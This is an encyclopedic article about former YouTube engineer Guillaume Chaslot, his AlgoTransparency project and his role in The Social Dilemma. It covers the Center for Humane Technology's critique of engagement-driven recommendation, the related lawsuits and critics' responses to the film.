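# Guillaume Chaslot, The Social Dilemma and the Center for Humane Technology

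## Who Chaslot is and how he joined the campaign

Guillaume Chaslot is a French software engineer who worked on YouTube's recommendations in the early 2010s and later became one of their best-known critics. He founded AlgoTransparency, which collects and publishes the videos YouTube recommends, and was a fellow at Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. He also appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix docudrama in which former employees of technology companies and outside researchers warn about the effects of social media.

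The Social Dilemma's website lists 21 speakers on a page called *The Film*. Several had worked at Facebook or Twitter, and three founded the Center for Humane Technology (the Center), the nonprofit most closely associated with the film. Chaslot is the only one whose entry mentions YouTube. The film therefore relies largely on him for inside testimony about YouTube, so it matters what he worked on there and when.

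### Recommendations, watch time and advertising

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks the items a platform shows each user. On YouTube it fills the "Up next" list beside a video and, if autoplay is on, picks what plays next. Google (2021) said that recommendations accounted for more than half of all views, more than either search or channel subscriptions. In *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, an essay for Wired, Chaslot (2019) attributed 700 million hours of viewing a day to recommendations, roughly 70% of the billion or so hours that people then watched daily. Google was counting views and Chaslot hours, so both figures could be right.

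Engineers have to tell such a system what counts as a good recommendation, and in practice they do it with numbers. Engagement is the general term for measures of user activity, such as clicks, viewing time, likes and shares. Watch time measures the minutes users spend viewing videos.

The engineers' choice of number makes a large difference. Suppose one video attracts 100 clicks but viewers give up after ten seconds, while another attracts 20 clicks and holds each viewer for ten minutes. The first ranks higher by clicks, but the second ranks higher by watch time, with 200 minutes against about 17. In 2012, YouTube gave video makers roughly this reason for its move from views to watch time. It said the old approach had rewarded videos that drew clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example.

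The new measure also counted what the viewer watched next, since YouTube wanted suggestions that would lengthen the whole viewing session. A two-minute clip that led to another hour of viewing could therefore do better than a ten-minute one after which people closed the page. YouTube warned creators that simply making their videos shorter or longer would not help.

YouTube earns its income by keeping people on the site and showing them targeted advertisements, as Scientific American put it, so more viewing means more chances to show an advertisement. In 2012, YouTube told creators that more watching would bring them more revenue, and it also argued that people who watched more were happier with what they had found. Chaslot disputes the second claim. He accepts that watch time measures something, but he doesn't think it measures whether the viewing did anybody any good.

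### From Go to Google

Chaslot told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that he had looked for the most complex doctoral topic he could find and settled on the game of Go. Maastricht University awarded him the degree on 30 September 2010 for his thesis, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. A program using this method chooses a move by playing out many partly random games from the current position, tracking which moves tend to lead to wins, and concentrating further playouts on those. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Guillaume Chaslot*, he was an author of the Go program Mango and contributed to another, MoGo. He worked at Microsoft between the doctorate and Google, according to his biography on AlgoTransparency's *Who we are* page, which gives no dates for the job.

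Accounts of Chaslot's time at Google differ a little. In the Wired essay, he dates his work on recommendations to 2010 and 2011, and writes that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on YouTube. MIT Technology Review (2018) reports that he was at YouTube in 2011 and then at Google, its parent company, until 2013, and that he worked on display advertising as well as recommendations. *YouTube has done too little, too late to fight misinformation* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2019) says he worked on recommendations until he left in 2013. His own dates are more specific and fit better with MIT Technology Review's account, so he most likely spent about a year on YouTube's recommendations and then a longer period elsewhere in Google.

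Chaslot told KQED that he noticed the algorithms he was working on at Google, and the advertising model behind them, were promoting videos about a flat earth and the supposed dangers of vaccines. He said he told his manager that he wanted to build something to get people out of their filter bubbles, meaning feeds that keep showing users what they already look at. The manager advised against it. Chaslot went ahead anyway and, by his account, Google fired him shortly afterwards.

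He described one such project to MIT Technology Review, a prototype he built in 2011 that drew on a user's Google search history. Someone who searched for "Ford Focus" would see specific results first, then results about cars in general, and further down the page, results about unrelated things they had searched for in the past, such as ice skating.

Neither Google nor YouTube addressed Chaslot's claim about his dismissal when MIT Technology Review asked them about it. The dates also don't fit easily with his being dismissed "shortly afterwards", since the prototype dates from 2011 and the dismissal from 2013, unless he continued the project, or began a similar one, after leaving YouTube. This doesn't show that his account is wrong, but his word is the only evidence for why he was dismissed.

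Chaslot's account of the company's priorities has more support. CJR cites a Bloomberg investigation in which former YouTube staff, most of them anonymous, said that managers dismissed concerns about misinformation because they wanted engagement to keep rising. This is consistent with Chaslot's claim that management had little interest in his proposals, though it doesn't show why Google let him go.

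### When watch time became the goal

YouTube made the switch in stages in 2012. It changed its suggested videos in March, as it recalled when it extended the approach to search. Eric Meyerson, then head of creator marketing communications, explained the switch publicly in August, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views With Updated Search*. The search change followed in October, when Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012) reported it.

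That same autumn, YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, roughly ten times the level then. Managers told employees that the target mattered more than any other measure, including revenue, and would guide every major decision, according to *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* by Amir Efrati, a reporter at The Information.

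All of this happened after the years Chaslot gives for his work on recommendations. That doesn't contradict him, since engineers can easily spend a year working towards a goal before the company rolls it out and announces it, but it limits what he can report first-hand. He can describe a team that was trying to raise viewing time and managers who, he says, did not want to hear about the side effects. By his own dates, he was no longer working on the recommender system once watch time governed it across the site.

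A YouTube spokeswoman told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that the recommendation system had "changed substantially" since Chaslot's time there and now took account of viewers' satisfaction, as measured by surveys, likes and dislikes. The system had certainly undergone large changes. Scientific American reported that Google Brain, the company's AI division, took over recommendations in 2015. It is harder to say how much less the system relied on watch time. When Fortune reported in 2019 on new measures of quality at YouTube, the company would not say whether it had abandoned watch time, only that it used "many metrics" to measure success.

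### AlgoTransparency

Chaslot therefore had to gather evidence about anything YouTube did after 2013 from outside the company. After Google he worked for some smaller technology companies, and for a time at Bayes Impact, a group that applies data to social problems. In 2016 he began tracking YouTube's recommendations with software that starts from one video and repeatedly follows the "Up next" suggestions. The project built on that software became AlgoTransparency, which EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* dates to 2017.

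AlgoTransparency's page lists a team of two, Chaslot and Sophie Monnier, and three outside advisers, including Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley. Small grants, and later the Mozilla fellowship, funded the project. EU DisinfoLab, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, reported that Chaslot worked mainly with journalists, partly because the tool needed some explanation, and that he hoped to make the data usable by anyone.

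In early 2019 YouTube announced that it would stop recommending conspiracy videos, and Chaslot welcomed the decision in a long Twitter thread. Tubefilter's *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube’s Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy* (2019) quotes him calling it "only the beginning of a more humane technology". By then the Center for Humane Technology was already using the phrase "humane technology" in its name.

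### The Center for Humane Technology

The Center grew out of another Google employee's complaint. In 2013 Tristan Harris, who became a design ethicist at the company, made a presentation titled "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", which spread widely among his colleagues. It argued that a few technology companies had enormous power over what people pay attention to and should treat that power as a responsibility. The following year, in a talk at TEDx Brussels, he introduced "Time Well Spent", an idea he had developed with James Williams and Joe Edelman. It held that designers should build for people's needs and values instead of trying to maximise the time people spend on their devices. Harris left Google in December 2015. In 2018 he founded the Center in San Francisco with Randima Fernando and Aza Raskin, the inventor of infinite scroll (a page that loads more items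 for as long as the user keeps scrolling). The Center campaigns against engagement-driven design, the practice of building a product, its ranking and its notifications to raise engagement. Its methods are public education, briefings for legislators and training for software designers. It now works on AI as well as social media, according to *Julie Guirado*, the Center's profile of its executive director.

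Chaslot's documented connection with the Center is fairly thin. He was the guest on *Down the Rabbit Hole by Design*, the fourth episode of its podcast, released on 11 July 2019. The Center's summary of the episode introduced him as an AI expert who had helped write YouTube's recommendation engine, and mentioned no role for him in the organisation. AlgoTransparency displays the Center's logo among those of its partners, and its biography of Chaslot describes him as an adviser to the Center. The biography is undated, but it refers to his Mozilla fellowship in the past tense, which suggests that it was written after the film came out.

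The Center for Humane Technology does not appear to list Chaslot as an adviser. The current board list in its *Team and Board* does not include him, though an adviser would not necessarily sit on the board. It is unknown when he became an adviser, what the role involved or whether he still holds it.

### The Mozilla fellowship and after

Chaslot's connection to Mozilla is much better documented. Mozilla says on its *YouTube* page that he received the award in July 2019 to support his investigation of AI systems, including the effects of YouTube's recommendations. In August, Mozilla announced that it would investigate those recommendations itself, which began a campaign that later produced its own studies.

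The podcast episode came out on 11 July 2019 and the Wired essay on 15 July, so Chaslot may well have written the essay before the fellowship began. Other appearances fall clearly within it. He spoke as a Mozilla Fellow at MozFest 2019, the foundation's annual festival, whose programme lists him in a session on algorithmic bias. This was probably the panel that Mozilla dates to 26 October, "The Algorithmic Gaze", on the dangers of systems like YouTube's. Late that year he gave a talk at a technology policy workshop on misaligned incentives, extreme content and possible remedies. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) describes the talk. In 2020 he spoke at EU DisinfoLab's online conference. The fellowship also helped to pay for AlgoTransparency, probably its most substantial use.

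Mozilla gives no end date for his fellowship. It still called him a fellow in an autumn 2020 news round-up, which noted that he and another fellow, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta, had appeared in *The Social Dilemma*. The film's own list instead describes him as chief executive of a company called IntuitiveAI. In March 2021 the French search engine Qwant presented him as the man behind AlgoTransparency in a short video interview, *Guillaume Chaslot* (2021).

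At some point after that he seems to have gone into government. Mozilla's *Senior Fellows* page, which lists him as a former fellow, describes him as a senior scientific expert in AI and data science at PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital platforms. PEReN answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs, and lends its data scientists to ministries and independent regulators, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2023*. Auditing algorithms is among its specialities, so the job would follow naturally from his work with AlgoTransparency. Mozilla doesn't say when he started. Its page includes fellowships that began in 2023, so it was still being edited then, but Chaslot's entry could be older, and it is unclear whether he is still at PEReN.

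## What Chaslot and the campaign argue

### The film and its invented family

*The Social Dilemma* premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2020 and reached Netflix that September. Its director, Jeff Orlowski, had made documentaries about glaciers and coral reefs. According to the film's FAQ, the project grew out of conversations with Harris and the Center, in which the film-makers came to see a parallel between the fossil fuel industry and technology platforms. They filmed in 2018 and 2019, then revised the film in spring 2020 to add material about COVID-19.

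The film mixes interviews with acted scenes about a fictional family. Ben, a teenager, agrees to stay off his phone for a week if his mother pays for a new screen. Three characters, all played by the same actor, represent the software behind the screen, with one handling engagement, one growth and one advertising. They win him back with a notification about a former girlfriend and her new partner, then feed him videos from the "Extreme Center", a political movement invented for the film. Ben skips soccer practice, brushes off a girl he had wanted to talk to, and ends up at a rally where the police detain him and his sister.

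### What Chaslot says in it

Chaslot speaks only about 200 words in the 94-minute film, going by the unofficial transcript from Scraps from the Loft (2020). His first lines of any length come just after Justin Rosenstein, a co-inventor of Facebook's like button, concedes that cable television has the same problem with polarisation because it also sells attention to advertisers. Chaslot says it worries him that an algorithm he worked on is increasing polarisation. He adds that, in terms of watch time, polarisation is "extremely efficient at keeping people online".

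The film then cuts to Ben, who is watching an Extreme Center vlogger complain about teachers. His sister Cassandra asks why he isn't at practice. He says he is catching up on the news, and she tells him it is propaganda.

Chaslot returns to explain what the viewer has just seen. He says the algorithm searches for a few powerful rabbit holes, and for the one "closest to your interest", although people think it gives them what they really want. (A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that leads a viewer towards ever narrower or more extreme videos.) Once somebody starts watching one of those videos, he says, the algorithm recommends it over and over.

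Harris follows with the story of Kyrie Irving, a basketball star who blamed a YouTube rabbit hole for his belief in a flat Earth. Chaslot then claims that the algorithm recommended the flat-Earth theory hundreds of millions of times. He warns viewers not to assume that only a few stupid people fall for it, because the algorithm gets smarter every day and will one day convince the viewers themselves of something false.

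The film gives no source for the flat-Earth figure. Even if the figure is right, it counts recommendations, and a viewer may ignore a recommended video or watch it without believing it. Chaslot draws conclusions about what people believe from what the system recommends, but doesn't say how many viewers are persuaded.

Ben's story fills that gap. It is the only place where the audience can follow the whole process, from a bored teenager to a street clash, and the editing makes it look like an illustration of Chaslot's testimony. But it differs from his account in two ways. Ben's phone combines several platforms, with a feed, messages and videos. The characters behind the screen also knowingly pick political videos, after one of them calculates a 62.3% chance of long-term engagement, whereas Chaslot's explanation doesn't require any person or machine to identify the videos as political.

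Chaslot's remaining lines are advice. He says he has switched from Google to Qwant because it doesn't store his search history, and that there are "tons of Chrome extensions that remove recommendations". Of these, only the extensions address the rabbit holes, though Qwant would help with privacy. When the interviewer remarks that he is recommending something to undo what he made, he laughs and agrees. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who has written a book urging people to delete their social media accounts, gives the blunter advice never to accept a video that YouTube recommends.

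### Why watch time might favour extreme videos

Chaslot had explained his reasoning at more length in a 2018 podcast interview with Ben Lorica for the technology publisher O'Reilly. Lorica's *The importance of transparency and user control in machine learning* (2018) quotes him on a team so focused on watch time that it overlooked other things. When the system behaved strangely, such as by showing violent videos, he says the engineers blamed the users and called the algorithm a mirror of society. Chaslot replies that the mirror isn't flat, because it enlarges some parts of life and hides others.

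For example, suppose a recommender system estimates how likely a viewer is to choose each video and how long they would then watch it. It multiplies the two to get the expected minutes of viewing and ranks videos by that number.

| | Chance the viewer chooses it | Minutes watched | Expected minutes | Satisfied viewers | Expected minutes × satisfied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 30% | 4 | 1.2 | 80% | 0.96 |
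| Video B | 10% | 20 | 2.0 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Video B, after one viewing | 20% | 20 | 4.0 | 30% | 1.2 |

Video B ranks first on expected minutes, although viewers are three times as likely to choose A. Suppose that watching B once makes a viewer twice as likely to choose it, or a very similar video, the next time. B's score doubles to 4.0, putting it much further ahead of A. The system has no information about politics or truth and has learned only that people who start B tend to keep watching.

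The same calculation explains Chaslot's phrase about the rabbit hole closest to a viewer's interest. A conspiracy video might hold somebody for an hour, but with only a 1% chance of being chosen, it scores 0.6 and loses to both A and B. The highest scores go to gripping videos on subjects close to those a person already watches. Each viewing can then make the person more likely to choose a video slightly further from where they started.

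This only shows that watch time rewards videos that hold people's attention. A good lecture can also hold people for 20 minutes, and if 90% of them were glad they had watched, it would beat A on either measure. Chaslot's argument about extreme videos also depends on the premise that extreme or misleading material is unusually good at holding attention.

Chaslot gives two reasons to believe this. The more interesting one concerns videos that say the media is lying. Viewers who believe them stop going to other news outlets and have more time for YouTube, so the system is rewarded for promoting distrust of YouTube's competitors, even though nobody designed it to do that.

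His other reason is about borderline content, YouTube's name for videos that come close to breaking its rules. Chaslot argued at a 2019 conference that the videos closest to breaking the rules get the most engagement, according to The Next Web's *‘YouTube recommendations are toxic,’ says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had admitted in 2018 that borderline content was more engaging. A Google spokesperson told the same conference that the company's studies showed people engaging more with quality content, but Chaslot said he was more inclined to believe Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg runs a different platform, so his admission makes the claim plausible for YouTube but doesn't prove it.

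Chaslot proposes changing what the system counts. He suggested to Lorica that it could aim for likes and dislikes, or ask viewers whether they enjoyed a video and whether it was helping them in their lives. In the example, multiplying each score by the share of satisfied viewers puts A ahead, 0.96 to 0.6.

Measuring satisfaction doesn't entirely break the loop, however. If a viewer comes across B anyway and the chance of choosing it doubles, B's weighted score rises to 1.2 and it overtakes A again. A would stay in front only if fewer than 24% of B's viewers were satisfied. A measure of satisfaction therefore helps most before the habit has formed, unless engineers give it more weight than this multiplication does.

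Chaslot also told Lorica that YouTube wasn't trying such alternatives, but in 2019 Google told The Next Web that its recommendations were based on surveys, likes, dislikes and shares. Chaslot's complaint is stronger if it is about how much those signals counted. A system can use surveys and still choose videos almost entirely by viewing time, and outsiders couldn't see how the signals were weighted.

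### The Center's diagnosis

Putting A first would also cut expected viewing in that slot from 2.0 minutes to 1.2, a drop of 40%. YouTube sells advertising alongside its videos, so it has an obvious reason to avoid that. The Center's argument is mainly about this incentive.

Near the start of the film, Harris rehearses a talk in which he lists the usual complaints about technology: stolen data, addiction, fake news, polarisation and hacked elections. He asks whether one underlying problem causes them all. His answer is a business model in which companies make money by keeping people on the screen. Advertisers are the customers, and companies compete by getting better at predicting what will hold each person's attention.

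In the film's account, this causes harm in several ways. Pulling down to refresh a feed rewards people only some of the time, like a slot machine, and they form a habit. Personalised feeds give people different sets of facts, so each side finds the other incomprehensible. Falsehoods spread because they are more interesting than the truth. Harris cites an MIT study which, he says, found that fake news travels six times faster than true news on Twitter.

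In 80,000 Hours' *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media*, Harris compares the situation with climate science several decades ago, when separate groups of researchers were studying separate phenomena. The Center calls the combined damage "human downgrading", and a host introducing Harris for Goldman Sachs said that reversing it was part of the Center's mission. The phrase reflects the idea that people have been watching for the moment when machines surpass human strengths and have missed the earlier moment when machines overwhelmed human weaknesses. Harris calls that earlier moment "checkmate on humanity" in the film.

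The film includes one sceptic, a man at a conference in Chicago who tells Harris that people also saw newspapers and television as a new level of influence. Harris insists that this time is different. Fernando's reason is that processing power has grown about a trillionfold since the 1960s, while the human brain hasn't changed. That reply is weak as it stands, because a computer doesn't become more persuasive in proportion to its speed.

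Raskin makes a more modest case that is easier to defend. He says platforms tilt the floor, so fewer people walk uphill, although anyone still can. His argument doesn't depend on anyone ending up like Ben. A slight change in what billions of people see could matter to a society even if hardly anyone noticed a difference.

If the business model is the cause, better habits can't fully solve the problem. The speakers recommend some, such as turning off notifications, but Harris describes the people running these companies as trapped by their incentives and their shareholders. He wants platforms to take responsibility for whatever they take over, such as election advertising or Saturday-morning children's television, and he expects no change without massive public pressure. Joe Toscano, a former Google consultant, would tax companies on the data they hold, and the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff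 would outlaw markets in predictions of human behaviour.

### Chaslot's narrower demands

Chaslot shares much of this diagnosis. He told The Next Web that YouTube had built its recommendations to get people addicted and waste their time. But he said there was nothing inherently awful about using AI to recommend videos, and that a well-tuned system "would be amazing". As a short-term fix, he would remove recommendations or limit them to channels the viewer subscribes to and emails put together by humans. He was using an extension called Nudge to hide recommendations because he still clicked on stupid things when he saw them.

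In the long run, Chaslot wanted transparency and real control for users. Arguing for transparency, he told Lorica that other people see it when a friend posts something disturbing on Facebook, but somebody can watch propaganda on YouTube for hours without anyone else knowing. That makes YouTube like a television channel that shows everyone something different without disclosing what.

In 2019, after the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election, AlgoTransparency found that, among videos analyzing the report, one by the Russian state broadcaster RT was recommended from the most channels. Google said it couldn't reproduce the result and rejected the method. Chaslot replied that the company could settle the question by disclosing which videos it recommends, but Google didn't do so.

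Chaslot's demand is easier to meet than the Center's because a government could order that kind of disclosure without changing the advertising business. Disclosure alone would leave the incentive to favour Video B in place, but it would let outsiders check whether that incentive has the effects the Center attributes to it.

### What the campaign has won

The campaign's first visible gains came in 2018. In January, Zuckerberg borrowed the phrase "time well spent" to describe changes to Facebook's feed. Google announced its Digital Wellbeing tools for Android phones in May, Apple announced Screen Time in June, and Facebook and Instagram added activity dashboards in August. These features show people how long they spend on an app and let them set limits or reminders. The Center can't take all the credit, since two large Apple shareholders had also publicly pressed Apple over children's phone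 use. The tools left it to users to limit their own use and did not change how posts and videos were ranked.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing them. The largest platforms, including YouTube, must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user, assess the risks their recommender systems create, and give approved researchers access to data. These rules are much closer to Chaslot's demands than to the Center's. Platforms may still rank by watch time, and they don't have to publish a full record of what they recommend.

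American plaintiffs have sued over the design itself. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing harm to a 20-year-old woman the court identified as Kaley. She said she became addicted to social media as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

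Section 230, an American law, shields internet companies from responsibility for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer and less intentional use. Their argument is close to the Center's view that the design causes the harm, whichever video is playing. The case offers less support for what Chaslot says in the film, because it was about a young woman's mental health rather than polarisation or conspiracy theories.

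YouTube argued that it isn't a social media platform. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused both companies a new trial in June, and both filed notices of appeal in July, so the verdict may not stand. One campaigner, in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), saw the verdict and another in New Mexico the day before as the end of the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children".

Thousands of similar lawsuits were waiting, and companies have settled some of the most prominent ones. YouTube confidentially settled a bellwether suit, a test case that helps both sides judge how the rest might go, in June, a month before another scheduled trial in Los Angeles, as Patton reported in *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (2026). In August four states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, alleging that it knew its products could hook children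 and lied about the danger, according to Ruwitch's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026).

That trial lasted barely a week. Meta settled the claims of 47 states by agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal came before Zuckerberg's expected testimony, the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported. The sum is far larger than the Los Angeles award, but no jury ruled on what Meta knew. A second test case in Los Angeles, against Meta and Snap, has reached jury selection, according to Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*.

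### The Center's turn to AI

By the time these cases came to trial, the Center had moved much of its attention to AI. In March 2023 Harris and Raskin gave a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which they described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI. They argued that recommender systems were fairly simple AI, and that the race for engagement had done great damage before society understood it. They called systems that generate text and images the second contact, and feared that a race to release them would do the same.

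The Center has since applied the argument to companion chatbots. It warns that companies that once competed for attention now compete for emotional attachment, and it has given technical advice in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son's death. The comparison with social media isn't exact, because the Center's explanation of social media depends on advertising, while subscriptions pay for much of the chatbot business. Chatbot companies still have reason to keep subscribers attached.

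Chaslot has no documented part in this work. His known contributions to the Center's campaign, the podcast episode and the film, are about recommendations.

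## How the film was received and what its critics say

### Audience and reviews

80,000 Hours, which interviewed Harris in December 2020, put the audience for *The Social Dilemma* at 38 million households in the first 28 days. Netflix then counted any household that had played a title for at least two minutes, so fewer will have watched to the end. Reviews were mostly good. On Rotten Tomatoes, 85% of 66 reviews are favourable, and the film's weighted average on Metacritic is 78 out of 100 from nine critics. It was nominated for seven Emmys in 2021 and won two, for writing and picture editing.

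The film's effect on its viewers is unclear. Swinburne University's *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media* (2020) mentions news reports alleging that many viewers had left social media or were taking breaks from it, but gives no figures. When CNBC asked Facebook about a possible fall in users, the company declined to comment.

Experiments with a different documentary give some reason for caution about viewers' stated intentions. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* describes three randomised trials of a film that urged people to eat fewer animal products. In one trial, the film raised the share of participants who immediately intended to cut down from 20% to 68%. In another, the researchers took more care to stop participants giving the answers they thought were expected, and measured what they reported eating 12 days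 later. The estimated effect was a reduction of a third of an ounce a week, with a 95% confidence interval running from about six ounces less to five and a half more. Deleting Instagram is a different sort of decision from eating less meat, but in both cases what viewers say just after a film is weak evidence of what they will do.

According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action*, people routinely cite *The Social Dilemma* as a reason for state and local policies such as school bans on social media, and the film helped prompt the federal litigation against Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snap. The Center is not a neutral judge of the film's influence, and the litigation had other causes. In 2021, the year before federal judges combined the cases, former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen leaked the company's internal research on teenagers and Instagram.

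### Facebook's rebuttal

Facebook replied in early October 2020 with a seven-point document, *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020). It accused the film-makers of sensationalism and of making social media a "convenient scapegoat" for difficult social problems.

On addiction, Facebook said its News Feed teams had no incentive to build features that increase the time people spend. It pointed to a 2018 change that favoured "meaningful social interactions" over things like viral videos and cut use of Facebook by 50 million hours a day. This is decent evidence against the crudest version of the Center's argument, that a platform always maximises the time people spend on it. But interactions are engagement too, and a company might well accept shorter visits if people came back more often. Orlowski says in TheWrap's *Facebook Criticizes Netflix Doc ‘The Social Dilemma’ for ‘Distorted View’*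 that the word "addiction" isn't the point, and that companies designed these apps to make people return.

On polarisation, Facebook said that most of what people see comes from friends and family and isn't political. It conceded that some posts from more polarising news sources get a lot of likes and comments, but said they were a tiny percentage of what most people see. A system that ranks by interactions will tend to favour those posts unless the company holds them back, which Facebook said it did. But in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal memos in which Facebook staff warned that the 2018 change was having unhealthy effects on political and news content.

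The "tiny percentage" is also an average, so it can't rule out that some users see a lot of polarising posts. If such posts make up 1% of everything people see on a platform, everyone might see a few, or one user in 50 might have a feed half full of them while the other 49 see none. The film's story about Ben requires only that some users have a feed like that one.

Facebook also denied that its users are the product. It said advertisers pay to reach people but don't learn who those people are. A blogger's reply, *Yes, you are the product, and other reasons you shouldn’t believe Facebook*, treats that denial as a reason to distrust the rest of the document, which seems too quick. Sandra Peter and Kai Riemer, two University of Sydney academics, give a better answer in *The Social Dilemma and platforms on The Future, This Week*. They agree that the companies don't sell personal data. On Lanier's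 account in the film, the companies sell a slight change in what people do and think, and Facebook's assurances about privacy don't address that.

### The people the film left out

Other critics shared the filmmakers' worries about the companies but objected to the film's choice of speakers. Pranav Malhotra made this case in Slate, in an essay that Portside republished as *The Social Dilemma Fails to Tackle the Real Issues in Tech*. Malhotra names three scholars the film could have included, Safiya Noble, Sarah T. Roberts and Siva Vaidhyanathan, who write about how large technology companies reflect and amplify existing inequalities. Black women had also long warned about online abuse, and the industry had ignored them.

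Malhotra thinks the choice of speakers distorted the film's diagnosis, because former designers naturally blame design for the harm. The critics the film left out would have asked who gets to make the design decisions, and Malhotra suspects that companies with more diverse staff would have been less surprised by hate speech. In the essay, Malhotra accepts that recommendations pull people into some rabbit holes, but not that they are the sole cause of polarisation or misinformation. Malhotra similarly objects that the film presents a rise in mental illness among teenagers alongside the spread of social media on phones without discussing other possible causes.

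Mozilla, which had given Chaslot his fellowship, agreed about the speakers. It tweeted in September 2020 that the film had "glaring omissions", including women and people of colour, as the technology site Built In reported. Mozilla also published a list of 11 books to read after the film, with all three of Malhotra's scholars on it. But two of its staff, Ashley Boyd and Audrey Hingle, called the film a major milestone in building a movement of users who demand better from platforms.

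The film-makers partly accept this criticism. In The Social Dilemma's FAQ, they say they wanted the people who had helped to create the problem to explain its causes, but that those people can't be relied on to solve it, so the publicity campaign would "pass the mic" to activists and survivors. Using insiders has some merit, since only they can testify to what managers told engineers to maximise. The campaign is a less convincing answer, because it could hardly match Netflix's audience.

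A reviewer for The Psychologist, who had worked as an expert for the American network CBS, offered the more cynical explanation that producers want short sentences, which former technology workers supply more readily than professors do.

Six months before the film reached Netflix, the Irish writer Maria Farrell (2020) described the repentant insider in *The Prodigal Tech Bro*. An executive has a kind of religious awakening, decides that his former employer is toxic, and returns as an expert on taming it, then gets think-tank money and TED talks. She wished these men well but asked why they got so much of the attention. In September, *Story ate the world. I’m biting back* (Farrell, 2020) applied this criticism to the film. In the parable, the prodigal son hits rock bottom and goes home hoping only to be a servant. Farrell complained that the technology executives skip this part and keep their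 status, then limit the discussion to remedies that insiders find comfortable.

Chaslot only partly fits the description. He was an engineer, not an executive, and he says Google fired him. But he did get some rewards of the kind Farrell means, including an essay in Wired and the fellowship.

Her point about comfortable remedies is a fair criticism of the film, which says much more about turning off notifications than about Zuboff's ban or Toscano's tax. Harris went further in his interview with 80,000 Hours, suggesting that Congress could bar large platforms from targeting advertisements by behaviour and make them charge subscriptions, with a subsidised basic version for people who couldn't pay. He also rejected the idea that people should protect themselves with browser extensions, which were Chaslot's main practical advice in the film. He compared that approach to building a nuclear plant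 in a town and telling the residents to buy their own hazmat suits.

### Claims of overwhelming power

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that turns an industry's boasts into warnings. Advertising platforms tell their customers that they can predict and influence what people do. In Vinsel's view, a critic who repeats this claim as a warning helps the platforms sell their product without having checked whether it works. Robby Soave, who reviewed the film for *Reason*, thinks most of the interviewees overrate their own inventions, and calls the film "pure moral panic".

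Harris leaves himself open to this criticism. He told 80,000 Hours that the companies hold 3 billion "voodoo dolls", meaning models that predict each user's behaviour more and more precisely. But predicting a click is much easier than changing a belief, and the film offers little argument that companies that can do the first can also do the second.

Harris has a better argument, which doesn't depend on comparing models of users to voodoo dolls. Drivers on a motorway turn to stare at a crash, he said, and a social network that treated attention as a sign of preference would count this as everyone wanting more crashes. That would be a mistake even if nobody had manipulated the drivers. Chaslot's explanation of watch time works the same way, and would hold even if no video ever changed anyone's mind. Vinsel's objection does apply to Chaslot's warning that the algorithm will one day convince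 the film's viewers of something false.

Harris was less convincing about evidence. He said the campaign wasn't trying to argue over TikTok's exact "addiction score" in a given month, and asked people to "zoom out" to the broad trend, as they would with climate change. But climate scientists could put the larger picture together because other people had carefully measured reefs, glaciers and oceans, and zooming out can't replace measurements like those.

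The charge of moral panic is easier to answer, although Harris made it worse by claiming in the film that nobody got upset about bicycles. Malhotra points out that people did. In a review published by the Hoover Institution, the reviewer quotes a historian on the freedom that cycling gave Victorian women, and finds it hard to believe that no critic complained about the effect on their families. Still, we can't tell from people's mistakes about bicycles whether they are mistaken about YouTube. The same reviewer thought the film neglected the benefits of social media but said it had scored "a direct hit" on a huge downside.

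### A manipulative film about manipulation

Casey Newton of The Verge complained that the ominous piano music made the film feel camp. Laura Alvarez Trigo, in an analysis of the film's persuasive techniques, argued that it tells a simple story of good against a poorly defined evil and uses some of the methods it condemns. She thought it should have helped viewers use platforms more critically. Elizabeth Pankova, in The New Republic, likewise criticized the film for relying on shock and entertainment under a "thin veneer" of activism.

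One short clip gives the objection some support. It shows protesters in Hong Kong pulling down a "smart" lamp post because they feared surveillance. People later shared the footage online with a false caption linking 5G masts to COVID-19. Some viewers evidently asked about the clip, because the film-makers explain in their FAQ that they chose it deliberately, as an example of misinformation, to accompany Harris's line about being bombarded with rumours.

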